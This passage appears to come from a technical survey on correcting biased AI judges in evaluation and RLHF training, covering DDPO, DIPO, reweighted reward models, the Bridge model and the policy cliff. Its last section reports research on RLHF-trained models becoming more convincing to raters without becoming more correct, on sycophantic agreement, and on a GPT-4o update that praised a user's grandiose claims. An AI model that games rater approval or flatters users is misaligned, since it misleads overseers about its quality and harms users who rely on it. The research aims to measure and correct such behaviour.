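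A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people approve 94.7% of outputs, and the judge approves the same share but picks them at random. The two agree on 90% of outputs and the judge has no average bias, yet its scores contain no information about which outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

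The correction also has to be measured separately for each policy. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. Ranking them by agreement with the judge reverses their order by accuracy, because each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the best possible savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the factor for GPT-4's judgments came close to two for some models. Graded scores helped somewhat, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, they raised the factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger savings are still possible where checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or where there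 is enough data to train a specialized judge.

### Correcting preference labels during training

Certification finds a bad policy only after training, but the same human labels can instead be used to correct the judge during training. In debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), Xia and colleagues apply the idea of prediction-powered inference to the DPO loss. They calculate the loss on N response pairs with AI labels, estimate its bias on n pairs with both AI and human labels, and subtract that bias. If the two sets of responses come from different models, they adjust the correction with density ratios between those models.

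Their theorem bounds regret under the human reward itself, relative to the policy that DPO would learn from unlimited human labels. Up to a constant, the bound is

(1/(βκ)) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the density ratios)]

Here ν is the rate at which AI and human labels differ, and v measures the complexity of the policy class. If ν is 10%, the correction reduces the sampling error as much as collecting ten times as many human labels would. The theorem assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class can represent the human reward, and that π_ref's probabilities and the density ratios are all at least κ.

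The last assumption is the difficult one because κ can be very small. In the three-response example, κ is at most 0.001, so at β = 0.1 the factor in front is at least 10,000. It is vastly larger for long texts, whose individual probabilities are minute. The guarantee does cover the policy that training produces, but the bound loosens as the rarest response becomes less likely. Rare responses also cause a problem in practice. Of 1,000 human-labelled pairs from π_ref, about two would contain the flawed response, and there is a 14% chance that none would, in which case nothing would correct the judge's preference for it.

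A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), adjusts the correction as the policy changes. At each step, the judge compares new outputs of the current policy with outputs of π_ref. DIPO then subtracts the judge's bias, which it estimates by reweighting the old human-labelled pairs to the current policy. If the density ratios are exact, this correction is unbiased for any fixed policy. DIPO doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, but the density ratios must stay within fixed limits, and they grow as the policy moves away from π_ref.

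For the judge-optimal policy in the example, the density ratio of the flawed response is 1,000. With 1,000 human-labelled pairs, each pair that contains this response changes the estimated win rate against π_ref by 50 percentage points. DIPO clips extreme ratios to keep training stable. If it capped them at 10, the correction would remove only 1 percentage point of a bias of nearly 100. The regret theorem assumes that clipping never takes effect and that the estimated preference probabilities approach the human ones. Estimates from a fixed, biased judge do not do so by themselves.

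In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues made the AI labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the originals for a fifth of the pairs. On a dialogue task, DDPO won 67.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 55.3% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 68.0% for DPO on the original labels. DDPO therefore closed about 93% of the gap between the two DPO results. Random flips are an easy case because they don't favour any kind of response.

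A more realistic test used labels from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standing in for human labellers. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and DDPO closed about 60% of the gap. Models also judged the results of both dialogue tests. The comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the human-labelled fifth of the data, so they don't show how much the AI labels added.

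### Reweighting the reward model as the policy moves

Error also arises when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, because ordinary training makes it most accurate on the starting model's responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, but weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting model to produce both responses. This makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses without any new labels.

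Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds W, the reward model's excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most W times a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The bound applies to one policy at a time. They note that each policy update requires a new estimate, and that even then the policy may not reach the optimum. Because retraining after every update is impractical, they retrain once every 100,000 training samples, so for most of the training the reward model is fitted to an earlier policy.

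In their language-model experiments, they also raise the weights to the power 0.001 to limit noise. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the weighting is far weaker than in the theorem. On a summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method's summaries won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% for PPO's. The winner was the summary that scored higher on a separate reward model. The same reward model had also supplied the training labels, in place of people.

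Much of the gain may come from a change to the KL penalty. After each retraining, the penalty uses the latest policy as its reference instead of the starting one, so the policy can move further from where it began. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with the new penalty, and 71.7% for the full method, so about two thirds of the improvement appeared without any reweighting.

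The weights can also exclude the most important evidence. In the three-response example, the judge-optimal policy never gives the good response, so only pairs with two flawed responses have any weight. The comparison that would show people's preference for the good response has none. If a judge labelled the pairs, reweighting only makes the reward model match the judge more closely.

### Modelling how judges differ from people

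A judge's bias might also follow a pattern that a few labels can reveal. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge, in which each response has an unobserved human score and

judge's underlying score = a · (human score) + c · (features of the response)

The features can include length, sentiment or formatting. Bridge works out the judge's underlying score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating. For a yes-or-no judge, this score is the logarithm of the odds of a yes. Bridge then fits the human ratings to these scores and features to estimate a and c, which a developer can use to recover the human score from the judge's. If the statistical model is correct, the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which allows confidence intervals and tests for each kind of bias.

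Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two datasets with 20 to 320 human labels. On average across judges, the corrected ratings were more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones. Most of the improvement came from a version without features. That version is useful for evaluation but would not change the judge-optimal policy. If a is positive, it rescales the judge's scores without changing their order, so the flawed response in the example still ranks first.

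Adding features can change the order, but only for errors that those features capture, and optimizing a policy against the corrected score rewards it for exploiting the remaining errors. Bridge's guarantee concerns responses like those that people rated, so it doesn't cover a policy that has shifted to producing other kinds of responses. Maia Polo and colleagues themselves warn about omitted features and an incorrect model.

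Correcting a judge for an assumed bias can widen its gap with human labels. In this study, all six judges favored length less than people did on both datasets, although developers often suppose that judges overrate long answers. The judges also gave less credit than people did for creative, engaging answers and more for bold text on Chatbot Arena. Lowering the judges' scores for long answers there would have widened the gap. The data are observational, so they don't show that length itself caused the difference.

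Corrected judge scores are safer to use in prediction-powered inference. If Bridge's model is wrong, the developer needs more human labels to reach the same precision, but the result isn't biased as long as the developer fits Bridge on separate data.

After any of these corrections, a developer can't assume that the new policy has the same human value as the old one, because even a tiny correction can change the policy completely. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several responses are equally good under a reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another. Rewarding randomness in the policy prevents such jumps but lowers the reward the policy earns. The KL penalty has a similar effect. At β = 0.1, a change of 0.001 in one response's score changes its odds by only 1%.

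### When approval rises without correctness

The sample sizes above assume that raters are right on average. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether that assumption holds when a model is trained for approval. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct, then compared these judgments with the true answers.

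"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports that training made the model more convincing but not more correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems.

These figures are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

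Other work also suggests a gap but does not establish its size. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating from the evaluator to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in preference data leads a trained model to agree with users uncritically. Lambert recounts an example of such agreement in a released product. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

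The possibility adds a term to every human measurement. Let r_R be the average verdict that raters would give a response under the conditions of the study, and V_R(π) its average over the policy's outputs. The judge's error then splits into two parts:

r_J − r_H = (r_J − r_R) + (r_R − r_H)

Human labels measure the first part. The second part, the verdict error, remains even with unlimited labels from the same raters. What 738 labels certify to within 0.05 is V_R(π), and the human value is

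V_H(π) = V_R(π) − E_π[r_R − r_H]

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters accept all of these and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 70%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and raters accept 60% of them, approval rises to 80% while correctness stays at 50%. In the three-response example, raters who don't check sources might give the flawed response 0.9. The judge-optimal policy would then score 0.9 on the human labels, although it is worthless.

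Like the judge's error, the verdict error depends on the policy, so measuring it on π_ref's outputs is not enough. Giving raters more time to judge the trained policy's outputs, and letting them check sources and run code, can reduce the error. So can having specialists review some of the outputs. Prediction-powered inference can then combine the two sets of verdicts, with ordinary raters in the judge's role and specialists supplying the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to people as well as models. If ordinary raters agree with the specialists no more often than the specialists approve the policy's answers, using the raters' verdicts can reduce the number of specialist labels needed by at most half. The specialists' own errors remain in the result, and their size has to be assumed where there is no known answer or later outcome to check them against.
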